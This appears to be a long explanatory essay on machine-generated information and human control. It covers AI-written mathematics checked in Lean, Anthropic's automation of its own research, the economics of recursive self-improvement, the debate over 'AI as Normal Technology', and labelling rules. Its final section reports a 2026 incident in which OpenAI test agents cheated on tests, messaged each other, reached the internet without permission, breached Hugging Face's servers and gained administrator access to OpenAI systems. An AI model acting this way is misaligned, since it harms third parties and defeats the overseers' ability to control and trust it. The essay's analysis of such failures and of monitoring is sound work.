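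Board games were the first great success of this method. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself and came close to the best human players. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from human games of Go, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), was given only the rules and started with random moves. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The rules are a perfect verifier because they always determine who won. They also define Go completely, which is true of few other subjects people want to know about.

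Absolute Zero, a 2025 system by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, applied self-play to programming. One language model both sets the tasks and solves them, without any human-supplied problems or answers. Each task is to predict what a short program will output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks whether the answer is right. The model earns a reward for solving tasks and another for setting tasks that it solves sometimes but not always, so the tasks become harder as it improves.

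The "zero" refers only to this last stage of training. The researchers started from Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba had trained on a vast amount of text and code, much of it written by people. Those models could already write working programs. AlphaGo Zero could start with random moves because any legal game has a winner, but random characters almost never form a program worth running.

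### The 722 mathematical manuscripts

The largest test so far of machine-made information with a verifier came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

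*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the collection four days later. OpenAI claims to have completely solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Only about a fifth of the results are counterexamples, which are often easier to find by search than general proofs. The model produced publishable results on about 9 per cent of the problems it received, so a large part of the work was telling the successes from the failures.

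About 42 per cent of the results, or some 156, come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which every step has to follow from basic axioms or from something already proved. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how a small piece of code, called the kernel, checks each step. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others. Lean applies fixed rules and, unlike a language model, makes no statistical guesses, so it doesn't share the model's weaknesses.

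The rest had no such protection, and problems appeared within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one invalidated a construction that the other two depended on, and it revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery of the error to OpenAI's own audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The low rate of corrections, 17 among 722 manuscripts, is little evidence that the manuscripts are accurate, because few people had read them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of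 the results to turn out correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A Lean proof establishes that a formal statement is true, but not that it is the statement mathematicians had in mind. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the collection matched the original problems. Lean code can also fail to match the paper it accompanies. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found such a mismatch in the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, that OpenAI published in September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different proof.

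The later checks that exist are encouraging. One of the boldest October results is that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition, so there is little risk that it differs from the intended claim, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean ran the checker on the proof and declared "full confidence" in it. Under the hypothesis, all the zeros in question have a real part of exactly 1/2, so this proof also confirms the October result for the zeta function, though not the paper's further claims about related functions.

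OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, had still not passed review in late November, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article. Dongryul Kim, a mathematician quoted there, said the result simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anybody understood the proof.

### Machine results built on other machine results

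Some of the manuscripts already use results from others in the collection. Leech and colleagues note that four other papers cite the zeta result, and that a proof about whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release, neither of which had independent confirmation. If three results in a chain each have an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 86 per cent. For ten results it is 60 per cent. The three withdrawn manuscripts formed a chain of this kind. Lean removes most of this risk by checking every result in the chain, but only if someone has formalised them all.

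This is the best evidence in this area that machines can add to knowledge and then build on what they added. Accumulation, by contrast, at best preserves what was in the original data. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, a Czech business article, suggests that verified proofs are also ideal training data that would protect future models from collapse. That is plausible for mathematics, but the article offers no measurements. A model trained on correct proofs could still lose variety if the proofs all used the same few methods.

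The results depend heavily on earlier human work. Scientific American reported that two of the ten results OpenAI released in August used ideas from recent human papers without properly citing them. OpenAI later proved that Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound, building on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College called the Riemann proof largely a victory of human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built.

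It is less clear who chose the questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect that the model came up with some itself. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, then in part of this work the machine chose the problem, wrote the proof and checked it with another program, and people were involved only at publication.

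### Where an outside check exists

How far this could extend depends on the kind of information.

| Kind of information | What can reject a wrong item | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in a board game | The rules | None within the game |
| Mathematical proofs | A proof checker | The formal statement may not be the intended one |
| Software | Running it against tests | Tests cover only what their author thought of |
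| Weather, traffic, positions of stars | Instruments | They measure only what and where somebody installed them to |
| Effects of a drug | Experiments | Slow and costly, and chance can mislead |
| What happened at a meeting | Witnesses and records | Both can be wrong or incomplete |
| Whether a joke is funny or a proof worth having | People's judgement | People disagree and change their minds |

A computer can run the check for the first three by itself, as often as needed and at little cost. Machine-made information has the best chance of replacing new human examples in these areas.

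Keeping information about the physical world accurate requires contact with that world, but not necessarily people. In the mathematics of model collapse, a "real" data point is one that comes from the true distribution, and a thermometer can supply it as well as a person can. Machines that read their own instruments could in principle keep their information about the weather accurate without any human writing. Reasoning from old text alone would not be enough, because even a model with a perfect memory of everything written up to 2026 could not work out last night's rainfall or what a town council decided this morning.

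Mathematics depends partly on human judgement, because mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true as well as whether it is. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have rejected it. The five physicists who approved the Yang–Mills result checked that its Lean code matched the problem, but they wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, argues for keeping human understanding at the centre, unless people are happy to leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI models as well. A field that made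 that choice could go on producing theorems without human readers, but a proof checker can't determine whether the field would still be doing what mathematicians value.

Instruments cannot replace human input when the subject is people themselves. A word's current meaning depends on how speakers use it, so a model that gets no new data from them can only repeat or extrapolate old usage. Small languages are the most exposed to this problem. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that they may suffer collapse earlier and more severely than large ones because they are thinly sampled in the data. They have little existing text and few people writing more, and a sentence that looks fluent but that no speaker would ever say can pass every automatic test.

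## Finding out what the machines still need from people

Even if proof checkers and instruments could replace every human writer, an information system would still need other things from people. If John Wilkins is right about what evolves, a test of independence has to cover the whole physical system, including who or what develops the models, operates and repairs the computers, makes the chips, generates the electricity and pays the bills. People now do part of each of these five jobs. The evidence that their part is shrinking is much stronger for model development than for the other four.

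### How much of its own development Claude does

Anthropic, Claude's developer, published the most detailed figures in September 2026. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where no person takes part. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

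Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Those records probably capture an agent's work better than they capture a conversation in which two researchers decide that an experiment isn't worth running, so the index may understate what people contribute.

A straight line through the two figures reaches 100 per cent in early 2028. But staff probably handed over the easiest tasks first, so the rest may go more slowly. Even at 100 per cent, people would still set the goals and supervise.

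People can supervise AI agents without watching each step. About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and Mint reports that it blocked about one decision in 47,000 that month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automatic review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

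Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes Anthropic's study of its own workforce, published in October. The combined working hours of the company's AI agents passed those of its staff in March 2026, but the agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22 per cent of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10 per cent the previous autumn. A Russian account of the study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), adds that the agents' hours measure how long programs ran, not how much useful work they did. In some teams, reading everything the interactive sessions produced could take more than half the working week.

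Computer engineers call this problem Amdahl's law. If AI did a share p of the work in no time, and the rest took as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p)

The work as a whole would go 1.35 times as fast with p at 26 per cent, and ten times as fast with p at 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, the tenth that people still did would take up all the time. Something similar happened at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Human code review became the constraint there once Claude was writing so much code.

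### Whether the pace of development has doubled

Estimates of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research disagree less than they seem to. The company's system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports no sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In November METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, concluded after 11 weeks of access to staff and internal data that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

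Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though it considers this share very uncertain. On a simple reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and its contribution alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The pace of progress can therefore have roughly doubled without AI causing all of the increase.

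The threshold of two also makes small differences look important. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report had a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

METR's estimate is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. The benchmarks also consist mainly of tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the main conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*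 (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

Staff opinion is a poor substitute for the missing evidence. In informal Slack polls in October, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company as much. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

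METR found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, though there were signs that the models' independent contributions would soon matter more. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the assessment.

### Engineering without judgement

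*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows what the assistants still lacked on harder questions. The team obtained two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the question behind each paper, six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for experiments and full access to the web. Each paper's original authors then graded the agent's version as they would a conference submission.

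The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

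The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. But the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the research. A verifier that rejects bad work helps little if the system can't produce anything better.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated one task and had nearly all the same failures, so the software around Claude probably did not cause them. Anthropic has since released stronger models. Still, the result fits METR's finding that models mostly assist, because an agent that can only do the engineering saves a lot of time for a team that knows which experiments to run.

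### When progress would keep accelerating

Even if AI helps with only part of AI research, that help could in principle compound, because better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong this loop must be for progress to keep accelerating with no increase in researchers or chips.

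Their model is about algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same level of ability with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. A gain in efficiency makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort finds further gains in efficiency. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if

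response of capability to efficiency × response of research effort to capability × return to research > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, measured while both are growing steadily. If the product is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one, and the growth rate falls unless people add more researchers or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their estimate of the first link implies that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set the return to research at 1, meaning that doubling research effort doubles efficiency, because both had been roughly tripling every year. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 per cent.

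The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive in early 2026. Studies had found no clear benefit at the start of 2025, when models scored about 16 points lower. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 per cent per point, so doubling efficiency would raise research effort by 48 per cent instead of 100 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they appear to be strengthening.

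Their inputs are so uncertain that the opposite result is possible. Engineers probably overstate their own gains, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year across all stages of making a model. The table applies their formula to these alternatives, assuming in every row that research effort triples each year. The loop sustains acceleration only if the value in the last column is above 2.

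| Yearly gain in efficiency | Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Further gain that follows one doubling of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 times | 1.48 times |
| 3 times | 2 times | 1.22 times |
| 10 times | 4 times | 2.27 times |
| 10 times | 2 times | 1.51 times |

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent rate would be 17 per cent per point, which is above the threshold.

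Crossing the threshold once also would not guarantee that the acceleration lasts. Suppose training a model requires two equally costly processes and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that one's cost to nothing, overall efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend on the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

The condition also holds the number of researchers constant rather than reducing it to zero, so a laboratory could meet it with a thousand people working there every day. A laboratory with no staff could fail to meet it and still make progress, though more and more slowly. A product above 1 would therefore show that progress feeds itself, but not that it could continue without people.

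### Copying, operation and repair

A system that could move to new computers and keep itself running there would depend less on its operators. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on skills they would need for this, such as obtaining computing power on their own. In two years, the best models' success rate rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* stresses that models improved only in controlled, simplified environments, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

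Real replication would require a sequence of these skills. If it took four steps, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of success, all four would succeed 13 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts would improve the odds, but security staff would reduce them if they noticed the first failure. The results are from 2025, so current models would probably do better on the same tests.

A successful copy would still depend on people. It would run on somebody's server, use electricity somebody paid for, and last until the owner noticed it or the server broke down.

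Software already does much of the routine work in a data centre, such as restarting programs that crash and moving jobs away from faulty machines. Replacing a burnt-out power supply or a leaking cooling pipe takes a technician, or a robot that can do a technician's job. Anthropic's index doesn't cover these physical repairs, so it could reach 100 per cent at AL5 even if no electricians had been replaced.

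### Chips and electricity

A data centre's most specialised parts are its chips, which come from a long supply chain with very few firms at some stages. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. Each of these companies relies on engineers and many smaller suppliers.

The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that rate, about 70 per cent of the capacity (1 − 1/3.3) is less than a year old. If the chip plants closed, existing data centres could probably run for several years because most of their hardware would be fairly new, but capacity would stop growing almost at once.

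Automated research might not make up for the missing chips. Some evidence suggests that past improvements in algorithms have helped mostly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic efficiency (A). With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, and raising it further has no effect. They also offer a less restrictive explanation, that researchers looked for large-scale methods because they expected more chips. If the supply stopped, researchers might find methods that suit a fixed number of chips.

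Electricity is the most urgent requirement, since backup batteries and generators last for hours or days. A new data centre also needs a grid connection, land and usually the consent of local officials, and people can refuse any of these. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects after local opposition, according to The Economist, which valued the projects cancelled over three years at $85 billion.

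The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks energy and chip shortages are unlikely to stall progress, because it has not seen progress level off so far. This is weak evidence, because the industry may not have reached those limits yet. If computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year for five more years, it will be nearly 400 times as large, and running it would take far more electricity than today even if chips became ten times as efficient.

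### Money

Better models also attract money, which companies use to buy more chips and build even better models. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors, not customers, finance most of the companies' spending. This loop therefore depends heavily on investors' expectations, which could change faster than the technology.

Customers have yet to see AI have much effect on their businesses. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Firms may still be learning to use it, and a tool can be worth its price without changing a company's overall figures.

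AI research could also advance faster than revenue. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help in the rest of the economy. If AI became far better at optimising its own training but little better at anything customers wanted, research could accelerate for a while without a matching rise in income. Investors would have to cover the gap between research costs and income or let the work slow down.

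The five kinds of dependence would take effect at very different speeds. The times below are rough judgements, not measurements.

| What the system needs | What people still do | How long it could run if they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Choose goals and projects, review results | Years, with models that go out of date |
| Operation and repair | Replace parts, deal with unusual faults | Weeks or months, as faults accumulate |
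| Chips | Design them, build and run the plants | Several years, until the chips fail |
| Electricity | Run power stations and grids | Hours or days |
| Money | Buy services and invest | Months, depending on reserves |

### Whether dependence gives people power

A system can be hard to control even if it would stop within days without human workers. The electricity grid needs thousands of workers every day, yet no government could switch it off for a month, because hospitals, water pumps and food shops depend on it. If AI systems took over payments, medical records and freight scheduling, the people who maintained them could stop them only by harming themselves and everybody else.

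The side that would lose less from a stoppage usually has more bargaining power. A data centre itself has nothing to lose, so the bargaining is among its owners, workers, suppliers, customers and neighbours. Neighbours who blocked data centres had a strong position because they had little to lose by stopping a building that didn't exist yet. Customers of a data centre that has run for ten years would find it much harder to refuse it. A single technician has almost no power if the owner can hire another, but all the technicians together might have a great deal.

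Power also depends on how many people do the remaining work. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, as The Decoder describes it, people still set the direction, but companies of 100 do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The machines in such a company would still depend on very few people, and most of the public would have no part in running it.

Mutual dependence can also become one-sided if people lose the skills to take the work back. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of beginners among Anthropic's new technical staff fell from 27 to 9 per cent. The company was also growing fast and reorganising, so AI may not have been the only cause. One AI developer is also a poor guide to the wider labour market. But if many employers stopped training beginners, they would eventually have nobody experienced enough to check the machines' work or do it without them.

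A planned outage could show how far this has gone in a way that staffing figures can't. If a tax office switched off its AI system for one day a year, it would find out which tasks its staff could still do, how much slower they were, and which tasks nobody remembered how to do.

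## Checking whether builders and institutions keep control

Controlling a system requires being able to stop or change it, knowing when that is necessary, and being willing to accept the consequences. Several incidents in 2026 tested whether AI developers met all three conditions.

### The case that people stay in charge

The fullest argument for continued human control is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable with electricity or the internet, which changed societies enormously but which people continued to run. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they think this requires neither drastic laws nor a technical breakthrough.

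They first argue that change takes time. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in methods doesn't produce a sudden change in organisations and laws. American factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and working practices around it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but only for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

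Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning in decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the medical-records company Epic, which did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and that input couldn't help doctors who hadn't yet spotted the condition.

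Slow adoption gives institutions time to act, and Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions have plenty of ways to do so. They would limit a system's power, meaning its ability to change the world around it, rather than its capability, which they expect to keep rising. An operator can give a program access only to what its task requires, log what it does, make its actions reversible, and install a circuit breaker that halts it when some measure passes a safe limit. Auditors can test it before and after release. None of this requires a person to approve every action, which Narayanan and Kapoor think would either waste the benefits of automation or lead the person to approve actions without checking them.

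They give developers and the companies that use AI the main responsibility for preventing accidents. Market pressure, liability and regulation are supposed to deter carelessness. Their best example is self-driving cars. Cruise took more risks than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. The example covers only four companies, including Tesla, so it can't prove that safety caused success, but what happened to Cruise is what one would expect if regulators had real power.

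A car crash is easy to see, however, and investigators can usually find out whose car it was. A misleading summary or a badly ranked page may harm many people slightly without any of them noticing. Social media, where programs choose what people see, is the example closest to the control of information, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say it went differently from cars and aviation.

### The main objections

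The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI rapidly taking over AI research, answered the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues that the most aggressive users, rather than the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. While hospitals were still struggling with sepsis tools, doctors began typing their cases into ChatGPT without waiting for approval. The reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Hours of use don't capture all of this influence, because an official could take a tariff formula from a single session.

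Another of its examples concerns information directly. In July 2025 an update to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. The company took Grok down briefly, and once it was restored, people went back to asking it whether things were true. The company knew about the problem and had the power to stop the system, but it would have lost users by keeping Grok offline longer, and nothing forced it to accept that loss.

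The AI Futures Project also points out that the barriers to adoption hardly apply inside AI companies, which face little regulation and can use a new model as soon as it works. The rapid rise in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads fits this view. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that the effects on everyone else would still be gradual. In September 2025, they restated their thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, writing that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and that a model can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design.

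The two sides disagree most sharply about alignment, which means training a model to pursue what its developers want. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and restricted access can give developers more time while AI is roughly as capable as people. But it expects developers of very capable AI to be in the position of an intelligence agency, which has to worry about its staff's loyalty as well as their passwords. Ordinary computer security assumes that a company's own software, such as a spam filter, isn't deliberately working against the company. Narayanan and Kapoor think control without alignment is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

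Other critics object to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep resembling earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* asks what human brains would have left to do if AI made most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. The original essay's answer is that people would specify tasks and supervise, much as factory workers now look after machines that do the manual work. Whether this supervision would amount to control depends on how much the supervisors can see.

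Part of the thesis is advice, which no event could refute. But two of its claims were tested within a year: that risks arise at deployment, and that control without alignment isn't hard.

### Who controls the flow of information

Developers have the most direct control over machine-written text. They choose the training data, the tests a model has to pass and the release date. They can also withdraw a model that runs on their own servers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) they have published, because other people run copies on their own computers.

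Website owners have less control over who collects their pages. Their usual tool is robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may fetch which parts of a site, but crawlers can ignore it. Cloudflare can block crawlers, and since July 2025 it has blocked known AI crawlers by default for new customers. This stops crawlers that identify themselves, but one that imitates an ordinary browser may still get in. Blocking also can't take back pages that a company has already copied. A site that wants readers from a search engine has a reason to admit that search engine's crawler, even if the same pages are also used in AI summaries.

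Some publishers sell licences instead, which works best for those with large archives. Courts can make it more expensive to take material without a licence. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But the judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use. The settlement therefore penalised Anthropic for how it obtained the books and gave authors no general right to keep their work out of training.

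Search companies control whether a page reaches many readers. Since March 2024 Google's spam rules have covered pages produced in bulk mainly to rank highly, whether people or programs wrote them. The rules still allow useful pages written by a model. Google reported that its changes that spring cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45 per cent. Outsiders can't check that figure, but it is consistent with Graphite's finding that AI-written articles rarely appear in search results.

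Wikipedia relies on volunteers to catch machine-written text. Since August 2025, administrators of the English edition have been able to delete an article without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs that nobody checked a model's output, such as references to works that don't exist or sentences addressed to the person who gave the prompt. The edition has since barred editors from generating articles with a language model. Volunteers still have to notice the generated text, and they may miss it if an editor has removed the obvious signs. An automatic detector would be a poor substitute because it would also flag some articles that people wrote.

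Labelling laws are meant to let people know when content was made by AI. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer AI generators to put a machine-readable mark in the output. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must also be disclosed, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. These rules took effect on 2 August 2026, although an amendment in July gave companies with generators already on the market a few more months to add the marks. Because reviewed text is exempt, a missing label would show only that someone had accepted responsibility for the text, which AI might still have written, even if everyone complied.

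Since 1 September 2025, China has required AI-generated material to carry both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data. Platforms must also check for the hidden label and mark material they suspect is AI-generated, which makes a second company responsible if the first fails to label something. But a user can remove a picture's hidden label by taking a screenshot, and copied text usually carries no file data.

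Most of these controls are limited by what their holders can find out. A website can block a crawler it recognises, and an administrator can delete a fake article they recognise, usually with little effort. Companies that owned both the machines and the logs faced the same limit in the 2026 incidents.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this; they were looking for a way to pass the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the main test had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most of the agents already had a correct answer, obtained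 by cheating, but they concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack did not help them pass.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI says its own customers' data were not affected. Together, the dates given by OpenAI, Axios and Hugging Face show how long it took to discover the breach.

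| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before OpenAI's alert of 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for others without permission | 68 |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission | 54 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts staff, who let the test continue | 22 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes testing | 14 |
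| 11 July | Agents begin to run code on Hugging Face's servers | 8 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 3 |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | 0 |

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before OpenAI knew about it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose agent was responsible. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. By then, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to part of it.

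OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time. Once it understood what had happened, it took the main model involved, a research prototype, out of use. OpenAI (2026) said in an update on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted access to it. The problem was that the right people didn't know enough. One team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled the July outage didn't know how serious this was. It is less clear whether a lack of knowledge explains the response to the alert of 27 June. Axios reports that the on-call staff traced the activity to agents and decided the test didn't need to stop. They may have misjudged the danger or been reluctant to interrupt the work, and the published accounts don't show which.

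OpenAI's training had probably made the problem worse. In one training run, agents increasingly looked for ways around their restrictions when their normal tools failed, and some received rewards for answers they got this way. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. This makes the AI Futures Project's comparison with an intelligence agency look stronger, although the agents were acting to raise their scores rather than to harm OpenAI.

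The breach also counts against the claim that risks arise only at deployment, because a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release damaged another company during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that running an agent with a route to the internet is a kind of deployment, and that the safeguards that failed or were absent are ones they recommend, such as restricted access and monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier monitoring didn't cover every training run and test in which models used tools. So the incident supports their advice better than it supports their prediction that market forces would lead companies to follow it.

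OpenAI then extended its monitoring. Programs now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company also tightened access to the internet and to model weights and began rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

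### How much outsiders could check

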